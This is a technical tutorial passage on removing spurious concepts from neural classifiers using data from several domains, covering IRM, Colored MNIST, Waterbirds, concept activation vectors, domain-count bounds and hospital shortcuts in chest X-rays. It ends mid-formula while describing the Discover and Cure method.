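# Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Classifiers with Data from Several Domains

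## What it means for a classifier to rely on the wrong concept

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a product review, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers today are neural networks. Engineers train them on examples labeled with the correct class until their outputs match the labels. This training doesn't restrict which properties of the input the network uses. If an irrelevant property happens to accompany a label in the training data, the network can use it and score well, but then fail on data where the two no longer occur together.

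Bird photographs provide the standard example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a network trained to tell them apart can get most of its training photographs right from the background alone. A network that does this will tend to label a gull on a forest path as a landbird. Other cases in the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) include pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers and a model of sheet-metal quality that relied on production speed when it should have used the forces on the metal.

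A concept is a property of an input that people can name, such as "water background" or "negative sentiment", and that a network may represent internally. A domain, which many papers call an environment, is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, one website, or one style of image. A spurious concept predicts the label in the training data, but its link to the label changes or vanishes in other domains. An invariant concept keeps the same relation to the label in every domain considered. In the bird example, the background is spurious and the shape of the beak is presumably invariant.

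A network transforms its input layer by layer into a vector, a long list of numbers, and its final layer computes the class from that vector. This vector is called the representation, or embedding. Any influence the water has on the predicted class must pass through it, which is why many methods for removing a concept modify the representation rather than the image.

Whether a concept is spurious depends on the task. For classifying habitats from bird photos, the background would be necessary and the bird would be the distraction. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, therefore leave the decision to the analyst. Eisenstein (2022) argues in *Informativeness and Invariance* that nearly every word in language data correlates with the label to some degree, so identifying the harmful correlations also requires knowledge of the subject.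 Comparing domains supplies some of that knowledge, but a person still has to choose the domains.

### Concepts, pixels and words

Some misleading cues are small and local. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) describes an example from natural language inference, a task in which a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" are correlated with the answer "contradiction". These four words are easy to find and mask. A water background is harder to isolate because it may be an ocean or a lake, blue or grey, and may fill any part of the picture. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the difficulty as a need to translate between two vector spaces, one of the pixel values and neuron activations that networks operate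 on and one of the concepts that people reason in.

Reliance on a wrong concept is hard to spot. A common diagnostic tool is the saliency map, which marks the pixels that most affected a prediction. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a dog on a bed that a network misclassifies as a cat. The map highlights a region, but it does not show whether the whiteness, the wrinkled texture or an object such as a pillow led to the error.

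Kim and colleagues tested whether people can tell from saliency maps which concept a network relies on. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each image, then tested them on images without captions to see whether they had relied on the picture or the caption. They showed saliency maps to 50 people and asked how important each had been. People identified the more important one only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered two saliency methods of the time, so the result may not apply to later ones, but any saliency map highlights pixels, which limits what it can show about concepts.

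Removing a spurious concept is also harder when it belongs to the whole text rather than to a single word. Eisenstein gives the example "the pizza was amazing", in a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" then predict a positive label. Swapping "pizza" for "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it, so a one-word edit is enough to separate the spurious cue from the real one. But if a classifier predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and its prediction changes when "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!", the unwanted concept is the sentiment of the whole text. In 2021, Veitch and colleagues considered it difficult to change a document's sentiment automatically. Language models can now do the rewriting, but somebody still has to name the concept and check that nothing else changed.

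### How a spurious link arises

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) distinguish three mechanisms that can make a spurious concept correlate with a label.

The thing a label describes may cause the spurious concept to appear. People carry umbrellas when it rains, so a classifier can recognise rain in street photographs quite accurately by detecting umbrellas. It will be less accurate in a town where people prefer hooded coats, and even less accurate on a sunny street full of parasols.

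A common cause may produce both the concept and the label. Ice-cream sales and shark attacks rise together because summer increases both, an example that also appears in *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023). Veitch and colleagues describe a similar case that could affect a classifier. If book reviewers are more upbeat than clothing reviewers and also give more "helpful" votes, positive sentiment will predict helpfulness across the whole site, although product type causes both.

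The selection of examples may also create a correlation between a concept and the label. Suppose a training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and that most romantic comedies reach that number but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then correlate with high scores in the training set, even if it doesn't among all films.

These mechanisms also explain why spurious links are unstable. The share of books on a website can change, and a filter on the number of reviews may apply in training but not in use. Neither change affects what makes a review helpful or a film good. More data from the same source is a partial remedy at best. A random sample of the world's bird photographs would remove the link between waterbirds and a photographer's signature that happened to appear only on them, but waterbirds would still mostly be on water.

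The right way to remove a spurious concept also depends on the mechanism. With a common cause, the genuine features of the input should be statistically independent of the spurious concept. That requirement would be wrong for rain and umbrellas. Rain produces both wet pavements and umbrellas, so a representation independent of umbrellas would have to discard much of its information about rain. The genuine features should instead be independent of umbrellas among the rainy photographs and, separately, among the dry ones. Kaur and colleagues prove that no single independence requirement is correct for all the mechanisms.

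### Colored MNIST, worked through

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a small test case called Colored MNIST from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. Digits 0 to 4 get the label 0, and digits 5 to 9 get the label 1. A random 25% of the labels are then flipped, so the shape of the digit agrees with the final label 75% of the time. Each image is then coloured red or green, depending on the final label. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain.

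Two simple rules are available to a classifier, one based only on shape and the other only on colour. With training domains of equal size, their accuracies are as follows.

| Rule | Training domain 1 | Training domain 2 | Both pooled | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all n training examples and looks for the classifier f that minimises the average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where xᵢ is an input, yᵢ its label and ℓ a measure of error. On the pooled data, ERM favours colour over shape. Colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25, or about 21%, of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75, or about 11%. Colour is therefore more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the best possible rule on the pooled data is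 to follow colour every time, and using shape as well does not help. The same is true within each training domain.

Trained networks roughly match this arithmetic. Arjovsky and colleagues trained a network with ERM, and it reached 87.4% accuracy on the training domains and 17.1% at test. Training accuracy is above 85%, the highest possible from colour and shape alone, so the network must also have memorised some individual images. Test accuracy is somewhat above 10%, which suggests that shape had a little influence. A network given only greyscale images reached 73.0% at test.

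The two columns to the left of the pooled one show that the reliability of shape stays at 75% between the training domains, while that of colour moves from 80% to 90%. The pooled column cannot show this difference, because two domains in which colour agreed with the label exactly 85% of the time would produce the same pooled numbers, and colour might then be a perfectly good cue. Somebody who kept only the cue with constant reliability would choose shape without seeing the test domain, and would lose 10 points of training accuracy but gain 65 points at test. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built this example, automates that choice by looking for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every domain.

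Machine learning practitioners often destroy the information needed for such a comparison. The makers of MNIST, for example, shuffled digits from different groups of writers so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that this shuffling discarded information about what stays stable from writer to writer.

### Locating a concept in a network

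The colour of a digit is easy to name and measure, but for most concepts an analyst first has to find out where, if anywhere, the network represents them. Kim and colleagues introduced the concept activation vector (CAV) to do this. To find a CAV for "water background", an analyst collects photographs with water and a set of random photographs, runs both sets through the network, and records the vector z that a chosen layer computes for each photograph. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of vectors. It computes a score w·z + b and classifies z as water if the score is positive. The CAV is the vector w, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary where the score is zero and points towards the water examples. Moving a representation along w makes it more water-like according to the linear classifier.

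The method doesn't require retraining the network and sometimes needs few examples. For one class, Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept from a search engine. But the procedure always returns some vector, even for a set of pictures with nothing in common. They therefore repeat it, typically 500 times with new random pictures, and keep a concept only if its measured effect on the predictions is consistent. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) also stresses that the vector depends on the random examples, and *α-TCAV* (2026) treats the CAV as a random vector with a distribution. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) documents that the CAVs of different concepts can also be entangled. If the direction for "water background" overlaps with the direction for "webbed feet", deleting one damages the other.

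A concept bottleneck model (CBM) builds the concepts in from the start. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split the classifier into two functions: g scores a list of named concepts from the input x, and f predicts the label from those scores alone, so the prediction is f(g(x)). They used 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, for knee X-rays, and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, for photographs of 200 bird species. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can correct that score, which updates the prediction. Accuracy was close to that of a standard network. The best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, against 17.5% for the standard network, and did slightly better than the standard network on the X-rays.

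Leaving "water background" off the list may not solve the problem, because the score for a listed concept can carry other information. For example, a score named "curved beak" may track signs of the species elsewhere in the image, and the label predictor then learns to use it as evidence of species. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines this on the same collection of bird photographs, with about 37% as its reference figure for the accuracy that the concepts alone support.

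### Waterbirds, CelebA and the worst group

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets that recur throughout this field. Sagawa and colleagues made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the training waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

CelebA is a dataset of photographs of celebrities' faces. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, with gender as the spurious concept. Blond men appear in 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

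A group is the set of examples that share one combination of label and spurious concept, so each dataset has four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the classifier is least accurate. Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks with ERM and measured 97.3% average test accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Poor accuracy on a small group barely lowers the average, because the average weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that data, so a classifier could get 40% of them wrong and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

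Training accuracy does not reveal the problem either, because the same networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images correctly in every group, including the rare ones. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) offers an explanation: a network trained on pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand learns the simple rule that green means cow and beige means camel, and memorises the few training pictures that break it. Memorising those exceptions does not help it recognise a new cow on a new beach. Recent work such as *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) still reports both average and worst-group accuracy on the two datasets.

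### The order of work

To work on a suspect classifier, an analyst first needs data divided into domains. The data may already be divided, for example by hospital or website. If not, the analyst has to construct the domains, as Wu and colleagues do by clustering the training images of each class with the help of an ordinary trained network. The spurious features have to vary between domains. If every cat in the data is on a bed, as Wu and colleagues note, there is no way to tell from the data that the cat matters and the bed does not. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) expresses this requirement mathematically, with a parameter for how much the spurious features vary between environments.

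The next step is to find the concept, for instance by checking which CAVs matter to the classifier in some domains but not in others. The analyst can then remove the concept from the trained network's representation, or retrain the network in a way that discourages it from using the concept. Some training methods, such as IRM, don't require this search. They penalise any dependence that varies between domains, whether or not anyone has named the concept involved.

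Testing whether a classifier relies on a spurious concept requires groups or domains where the link between that concept and the label is absent or reversed. On the training domains of Colored MNIST, for example, a classifier that uses colour will always look better than one that uses digit shape.

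## How many domains are needed, and how different they must be

Before training, an analyst should check that the spurious links differ enough between the domains. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, by Yibo Zhou and colleagues, gives a detailed mathematical account of how many domains are needed and how different they must be. It covers a simplified, linear setting, where a reader can follow the arithmetic by hand.

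### A linear model

The model treats each input as a vector X of d numbers, such as the representation that a trained network computes. The space of these vectors splits into an invariant subspace with k dimensions and a perpendicular spurious subspace with the remaining d − k. Every X is the sum of a part X_inv in the invariant subspace and a part X_sp in the spurious one. The distribution of the label Y given X_inv is the same in every domain, but the distribution of X_sp given X_inv differs between at least two domains. The task is to recover the invariant subspace from examples so that a classifier can ignore X_sp.

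The clearest results concern a special case in which the label produces the spurious features, as rain produces umbrellas. In domain e,

Y = w·X_inv + ε

X_sp = μ(e)Y + η

where ε and η are random noise and w has length 1. Y is a number here rather than a class, which simplifies the mathematics. The vector μ(e) has one entry for each spurious dimension, and each entry is the strength of that feature's link to the label. Domains differ only in μ(e).

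Zhou and colleagues describe the differences between domains with two quantities. One is the separation parameter γ, which measures how much individual spurious features shift between domains. For a fixed value of X_inv, each spurious feature has an expected value in each domain, and its range is the gap between the highest and lowest of these. γ is the root mean square, over all values of X_inv, of the largest range among the features. In the special case above, γ is the largest difference in any single link strength between any two domains.

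The environment-difference matrix F covers combinations of features as well. It is the sum, over all pairs of domains e and e′,

F = Σ (μ(e) − μ(e′))(μ(e) − μ(e′))ᵀ

For any direction u of length 1 in the spurious subspace, uᵀFu is the sum of the squared differences in link strength along u across domains. If the sum is zero, the link is the same in every domain. The smallest eigenvalue of F is the smallest such sum for any direction, so it measures how well the domains reveal the combination of spurious features that is hardest to detect.

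If μ(e) is identical in all domains, inputs and labels have the same joint distribution in each, so the analyst effectively has only one domain. Any subspace, even a purely spurious one, then predicts the label in the same way in every domain. More examples make the estimate of that distribution more precise, but even an exact estimate would not identify the invariant part.

### An example with two spurious concepts

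Suppose bird photographs from two websites have two spurious concepts, a water background and a grey sky. The strengths of their links to the label "waterbird" are (0.9, 0.8) on website A and (0.6, 0.5) on website B. Both links are 0.3 weaker on B, so each concept looks unstable when the analyst examines it separately.

The water score minus the grey-sky score has the same link strength on both websites, 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 on A and 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 on B. The two websites differ only along the direction (1, 1), so comparing them cannot reveal that the combination (1, −1) is spurious. A method that searches for stable predictors would accept "more water than grey sky" as evidence of a waterbird, because it is weakly predictive and perfectly stable in these data.

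A third website, C, with link strengths (0.9, 0.3), exposes the combination because the combination's link there is 0.6. Website D, with (0.9, 0.75), would be less useful as the third website because it is nearly a copy of A.

| Training domains | Link of "water minus grey sky" | γ | Smallest eigenvalue of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A, B and D | 0.1, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.002 |
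| A, B and C | 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.176 |

γ is 0.3 for A and B even though they hide one direction completely. Zhou and colleagues give the same warning in general terms: a large separation in individual features can leave some combinations almost undisturbed.

The example also shows why a minimum number of domains is needed. E domains supply at most E − 1 independent difference vectors. To expose every direction in a spurious subspace of d − k dimensions, F must have full rank, which takes at least d − k + 1 domains. Zhou and colleagues prove that full rank is enough to identify the invariant subspace, except in numerical coincidences that have probability zero.

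Full rank is sufficient but not necessary. The condition counts every spurious dimension, including those with no link to the label in any domain, which a classifier gains nothing from using. It would require hundreds of domains for a modern representation with hundreds of dimensions, but far fewer can work if only a few directions carry spurious links. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) used 768-dimensional text representations and only two training domains, and IRM beat ERM in all nine of its main tests, each of which had a single planted cue.

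### Earlier counts of domains

Arjovsky and colleagues had already derived a sufficient number of domains for IRM in a linear setting. In their model, the label depends linearly on hidden invariant variables, and the input is a linear mixture of these with spurious variables. If the representation has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent directions of a d-dimensional input, then d − r + d/r domains are enough for a predictor that is invariant across the training domains to be invariant across all domains. This number falls as r increases. With d = 20, it is 21 for r = 4 and 12 for r = 10.

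The domains must also be in "linear general position", which roughly means that each one adds a constraint that the others do not imply. Two random halves of one dataset fail this condition because they have the same distribution. Splitting a dataset by an arbitrary variable may instead create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariant relation that the analyst wants to keep.

Arjovsky and colleagues call their count of required domains pessimistic. In one of their simulations, with 10 invariant and 10 spurious features, IRM used only three training domains and still estimated the weights more accurately than the other methods in every variant. They suspected that in many problems the same predictor can be optimal in two domains only if it uses the invariant features, but they had not proved which problems these are.

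In *Iterative Feature Matching*, Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) showed that IRM can fail when there are too few domains. If there are no more domains than spurious dimensions, and the spurious averages are linearly independent across domains, some purely spurious feature always has the same optimal final classifier in every training domain. IRM may rely on that feature if it predicts the label better than the invariant ones.

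They also proposed a method that needs far fewer domains. It uses covariances, which describe how features spread and vary together, and divides the training domains into small batches. With the first batch, it finds the largest set of directions along which the features' covariances, given the label, match across all the batch's domains. It discards the other directions and repeats the search on the remaining ones with a new batch. A spurious direction that happens to match in one batch is unlikely to match in the next. Each round removes a constant fraction of the spurious dimensions, so the number of domains needed grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious dimensions.

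This saving depends on strong assumptions. Given the label, the invariant features must have the same distribution in every domain, and the covariances of the spurious features must contain a random component that differs from domain to domain. The proof also assumes unlimited examples in each domain. Chen and colleagues mention that another algorithm needs only a constant number of domains under the same assumptions, but they consider it too brittle to use outside them. In simulations with 3 invariant and 32 spurious features and 1,000 examples per domain, their own method still had the highest test accuracy for a given number of domains.

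| Result | Number of domains | For d = 20 with 4 invariant dimensions | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-rank condition (Zhou and colleagues) | d − k + 1 is the minimum for full rank, which is sufficient | 17 | Linear and Gaussian; only the links to the label vary |
| IRM guarantee (Arjovsky and colleagues) | d − r + d/r is sufficient | 21 | Linear; domains in general position |
| IRM failure (Chen and colleagues) | d − k or fewer can fail | 16 or fewer | Linear; spurious averages linearly independent |
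| Iterative Feature Matching (Chen and colleagues) | Proportional to log(d − k), up to smaller factors | No exact figure | Linear; random covariances; unlimited examples |

An analyst can rarely verify these assumptions for a real dataset, so the table is of limited use for deciding how many hospitals or websites to recruit. It is useful mainly for showing that the number depends on the dimensions along which spurious links vary and on how much of each domain's distribution the method uses.

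### How many examples each domain needs

Identifying the invariant subspace from a finite sample is harder than identifying it from known distributions. For the special case in which domains differ only in their links to the label, Zhou and colleagues derive a critical number of examples per domain:

n* = C · k(d − k) / (E γ²)

Here E is the number of domains, and k(d − k) is the number of parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. If the number of examples per domain, n, is at least 2n*, some estimator has a squared error that shrinks in proportion to k(d − k)/(nEγ²). If n is at most n*/2, every estimator has a worst-case error above a fixed constant.

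The constant C depends on noise levels and other properties that an analyst won't know, so the formula is better for comparing plans than for setting a target. Multiplying both sides by E gives the total number of examples required, and E cancels on the right-hand side. A new domain that resembles the old ones therefore helps no more than the same number of extra examples from an existing domain. If the new domain instead doubles γ, the required total falls to a quarter.

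The formula assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F is at least a fixed multiple of γ², so that no direction is nearly hidden. When this assumption fails, the eigenvalue replaces γ² in the formula. In the bird example, using website D instead of website C would then require about 87 times as many examples.

Simulations by Zhou and colleagues with 20 features, 4 of them invariant, are consistent with this. When they raised γ from 0.1 to 0.6, the share of invariant features that their method correctly selected rose from 20% to 100%. Picking 4 features at random would also get 20% right on average, so the method did no better than chance at γ = 0.1. In a separate comparison, increasing the sample from 200 to 2,000 examples raised the share from 70% to 100%.

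### When no fast method may exist

Even with diverse domains and enough examples, finding the invariant part may take too long. Zhou and colleagues construct problems in which exhaustive search, which tries essentially every direction, finds the invariant one from a moderate number of examples. Under their assumption, no algorithm can find it from that many examples in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Exhaustive search takes exponentially longer. The result holds with as few as two domains.

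The assumption is that no fast algorithm solves a certain search problem. A label depends on a few of many features through one hidden direction, and the task is to find that direction with enough data to recognise it once somebody proposes it. Part of the motivation comes from the planted clique problem, in which somebody hides a group of mutually connected points in a large random network. Researchers widely believe that no fast algorithm finds the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the number of points. Zhou and colleagues do not derive their assumption from that belief, however, and they point out that simple averaging solves a close variant of their problem, in which the hidden direction shows up in the covariance between the features and the label.

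The hard case with several domains consists of examples of the search problem, drawn independently in each domain, with one added spurious feature whose link to the label varies. This feature is easy to spot because its covariance with the label changes between domains. All the difficulty lies in finding the genuine signal among the remaining features. The theorem therefore proves that invariant learning can be intractable when the genuine signal is well hidden, but it doesn't imply that detecting an unstable feature is hard.

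Zhou and colleagues do not claim that typical datasets are this difficult. They list conditions under which fast methods succeed, for instance when spurious features' correlations with the label clearly vary between domains and invariant features' correlations do not. In their simulations with deliberately confusing features, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search to reach the same accuracy.

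### Benchmarks with low and high diversity

Zhou and colleagues also trained classifiers on low-diversity and high-diversity versions of Colored MNIST, CelebA and Waterbirds. Besides ERM and IRM, they used group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. The worst-group accuracies were as follows.

| Dataset | Method | Low diversity | High diversity |
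|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | ERM | 54% | 76% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM | 61% | 84% |
| CelebA | ERM | 76% | 89% |
| CelebA | IRM | 82% | 90% |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 85% | 91% |
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68% | 84% |
| Waterbirds | IRM | 74% | 86% |
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 79% | 87% |

Every method did better with high diversity, but "diversity" in this table partly reflects the strength of the bias. For Colored MNIST, Zhou and colleagues varied the gap between the training domains' colour links, from γ = 0 in the low-diversity setting to 0.8 in the high one. For CelebA and Waterbirds, they instead lowered a spurious bias that all domains shared, from 0.9 to 0. Weakening a shared bias helps any classifier, even one like ERM that ignores domains. ERM gained the most, 13 points on CelebA and 16 on Waterbirds, compared with 8 and 12 for IRM. The results on these two datasets therefore provide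 little evidence about the value of comparing domains.

The Colored MNIST rows are closer to the theory, but IRM leads ERM by 7 points even at γ = 0. The colour links are identical there, so comparing domains should reveal nothing, and something else about the training must explain the lead. The task was also much easier than the original Colored MNIST. With 2,000 examples and γ = 0.4, a network given only greyscale images was 93% accurate on unseen domains, whereas the flipped labels in the original version limit such a network to about 75%.

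More data did not make up for a lack of diversity in these experiments. IRM's worst-group accuracy on Colored MNIST was 61% with 2,000 examples and γ = 0, but 76% with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.4.

### Measuring diversity before training

The diagnostic that Zhou and colleagues recommend is cheap. The analyst trains an ordinary classifier with ERM and records its representation for every example. For each feature j of the representation and each domain e, the analyst computes the correlation ρⱼ(e) between the feature and the label, and then the range

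vⱼ = maxₑ ρⱼ(e) − minₑ ρⱼ(e)

The estimate of diversity is the median of these ranges over all features. It was between 0.12 and 0.22 in the low-diversity benchmark settings and between 0.38 and 0.45 in the high-diversity ones. If the estimate is small, the advice is to look for domains of a different kind before collecting more examples from similar ones, though Zhou and colleagues do not propose a threshold for what counts as small.

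The measurement has several weaknesses that an analyst can partly correct for.

- A median hides rare problems. If only a tenth of the features are spurious, their ranges can be very large without moving it, so the analyst should also look at the largest individual ranges.
- Small samples inflate the ranges. A correlation estimated from 100 examples has a standard error of about 0.1, so three identical domains of that size would typically show a range of around 0.15 by chance. Reassigning examples to domains at random and repeating the calculation gives a baseline.
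- The ranges describe one feature at a time. Websites A and B in the bird example would pass, although they hide a whole direction.
- A genuine feature can have a varying correlation too. Bone spurs may predict arthritis in the same way at two clinics but correlate with it less at a clinic where almost no patient has any.

The analyst should also take the measurement before applying an invariance method, which can lower it. When Zhou and colleagues tracked the measurement during IRM training on Colored MNIST, it fell from 0.040 to 0.011 while worst-group accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, because the network was discarding colour.

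The matrix F is more informative than the ranges about hidden combinations. A handful of domains is far too few to estimate F for hundreds of raw features, but an analyst who suspects five particular concepts can score each example on those five, for instance with CAVs, and compute F from the scores. Six suitably different domains are then enough to give F full rank, though the check covers only those five concepts.

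### Text domains built around a known bias

Real datasets are rarely divided into the kinds of domains that the theory requires. The WILDS benchmark covers naturally occurring differences, such as those between hospitals or groups of reviewers, and Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training there. An analyst who already knows of a bias can instead build domains in which the bias varies in strength.

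In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't* (2021), Dranker, He and Belinkov tested this approach on natural language inference, moving in steps from artificial to natural biases. In a toy task with strings of letters, they appended a letter that agreed with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 90% in the other. They then added artificial tokens to real sentence pairs, with 70% and 90% agreement.

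Finally, Dranker and colleagues used biases that the datasets already contained. The wording of the second sentence alone often gives away the label, and sentence pairs with many words in common tend to be labeled "entailment", meaning that the first sentence implies the second. Since these biases can't be switched on and off, they trained a separate model that was given only the biased feature. They sorted the examples by whether this model's prediction was right, wrong or too uncertain to count, then made two domains by mixing examples it predicted correctly and incorrectly in proportions of 70:30 and 90:10.

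The table shows results on test examples where the cue points to the wrong answer. The last row is an F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, and the other rows are accuracies.

| Spurious cue | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Letter added to toy strings | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Token added to real sentences | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Natural wording of the second sentence | 62.6 | 65.1 |
| Natural word overlap | 62.7 | 64.1 |

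IRM's advantage shrank from 100 points to about 2 as the task became more natural. In the last two rows, the advantage is similar to or smaller than the variation between IRM runs with different random seeds. IRM also did no better than ERM on two outside test sets for related biases.

Part of the explanation is that relying on the cue helped ERM less. In the toy task, the cue was more reliable than the genuine signal, as colour is in Colored MNIST. With real sentences and artificial tokens, a model trained without the tokens was correct about 89% of the time, while the token matched the label only 80% of the time on average. ERM therefore used both, which left IRM less room to improve on it.

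Dranker and colleagues also found that a difference in bias strength between domains was not enough by itself. The bias prevalence, meaning the share of examples that contain the cue at all, mattered too. Examples without the cue carry no information about its instability, and IRM lost its advantage as the prevalence fell. IRM also lost its advantage on small training sets, and some runs fell to near-chance accuracy. An analyst who builds domains this way should therefore count the examples that contain the cue as well as compare the cue's reliability across domains.

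### When the domain itself becomes a shortcut

Adding a domain can also make a classifier worse. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to detect diseases in chest X-rays from four public collections, treating each as one hospital. For every ordered pair of hospitals and each of nine labels, they compared a network trained on one hospital with a network trained on both. They tested each network on both hospitals and recorded its accuracy on the worst of four groups: patients with and without the disease at each hospital.

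Adding the other hospital's data lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons, even though that hospital was part of the test. The cause appears to be that disease rates differ between the hospitals' collections. For example, edema is present in 26% of the images in one collection and 1.2% of those in another. Knowing the hospital doesn't help predict edema within either collection, but pooling them makes the hospital's identity a spurious concept, because an image from the first is about 21 times as likely to show edema.

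To check this explanation, Compton and colleagues looked at which patients the networks got wrong. A network that relies on the hospital should become more accurate for sick patients at the hospital with more disease and for healthy patients at the other, and less accurate for everyone else. They found this pattern in 37 of the 47 cases. Extra data almost always helped the networks detect an enlarged heart, which is relatively easy to see, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see. The networks were weak, with median worst-group accuracies of 36% and 16% for these two conditions respectively, so the size of the effect may differ for stronger models.

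It is easy to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. A linear classifier could tell the hospitals apart almost perfectly from the networks' representations, including hospitals that had supplied no training data. A network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image picked the correct one of four hospitals 73% of the time.

Ordinary photographs contain similar traces. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other programs to use. The researchers could predict the camera model and the image-compression settings from these representations at well above chance. To find out why, they recompressed the ImageNet photos so that each class of object tended to have its own compression setting. The more closely the settings followed the classes, the more compression interfered with object recognition.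 When the settings were independent of the classes, predictions of compression from the network's representations fell nearly to chance. Blurring, colour changes and greyscale conversion during training also reduced the network's sensitivity to compression.

Two domains can therefore look alike to a person and still differ in ways a network can detect. An analyst can test for this by training a linear classifier to predict the domain from the network's representation. If the classifier succeeds, and the label is more common in some domains than in others, the network can use the domain as a shortcut for predicting the label.

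The obvious remedy is to balance the data by discarding examples until the label is equally common in each domain. Compton and colleagues found that balancing improved 45 of the 47 harmful combinations, but only 33 of them then beat training on a single hospital. Where the extra hospital had already helped, balancing made results worse in 26 of 61 cases, probably because it discarded data. Reweighting the examples would avoid that loss, but Compton and colleagues did not test it.

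Unequal label proportions also cause errors in methods that compare domains instead of pooling them. Suppose a sign on an X-ray is ten times as common in patients with edema as in patients without it, at every hospital. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the sign has a 78% chance of edema at a hospital where 26% of patients have edema, and an 11% chance where 1.2% do. A method such as IRM would treat the link between the sign and edema as unstable and might discard a genuine sign of edema. Grunenwald and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping class proportions equal across domains.

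## Finding the concepts a classifier wrongly relies on

An analyst who has several sufficiently different domains can use them to find out which concepts a classifier should not be relying on. The search has four steps:

1. Assemble candidate concepts, such as "bed", "grass" and "ears".
2. Measure how strongly the classifier ties each candidate to each class.
3. Repeat the measurement in every domain and see how much the result varies.
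4. Decide which of the unstable candidates are spurious for the task.

The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the CAV, is a common measure of the link between a concept and a class. To compute it, the analyst moves the representation of each photograph in a set a small step along the concept's CAV and finds the share of photographs for which the class score rises. A share near 50% means the concept has no consistent effect. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) computed this share for the concept "dog" in a network with 1,000 classes. It was about 70% for dog breeds and mostly close to 50% for other classes.

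In a single domain, "ears" and "bed" may both raise the score for "cat", so the third step is needed to tell them apart.

### How Discover and Cure scores a concept

Discover and Cure (DISC), the method of Wu and colleagues, is the clearest worked example of this search. Its candidates come from a concept bank, a list of 224 named concepts in six categories: colour, texture, nature, city, household and others. Wu and colleagues generated 200 images of each concept with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image program, using the concept's name as the prompt. Real photographs have correlations of their own, such as the people who often appeared in pictures of trees in one annotated collection. Each CAV comes from 150 images of the concept and 150 images of other concepts.

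The environments come from the clustering mentioned earlier, which uses the representations and predictions of an ERM network. DISC forms each environment by combining one cluster from every class. A later section covers how well such clusters replace real domains.

The score itself comes from the network's final layer, whose weights form a matrix with one row per class and one column per entry of the representation. For each environment j, DISC computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to these weights. This gradient matrix, Mⱼ, describes how training on that environment alone would change the final layer. The score of concept i for class y is the product of the concept's CAV, vᵢ, and the matrix row for that class:

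tᵢ(j) = vᵢ · Mⱼ,ᵧ

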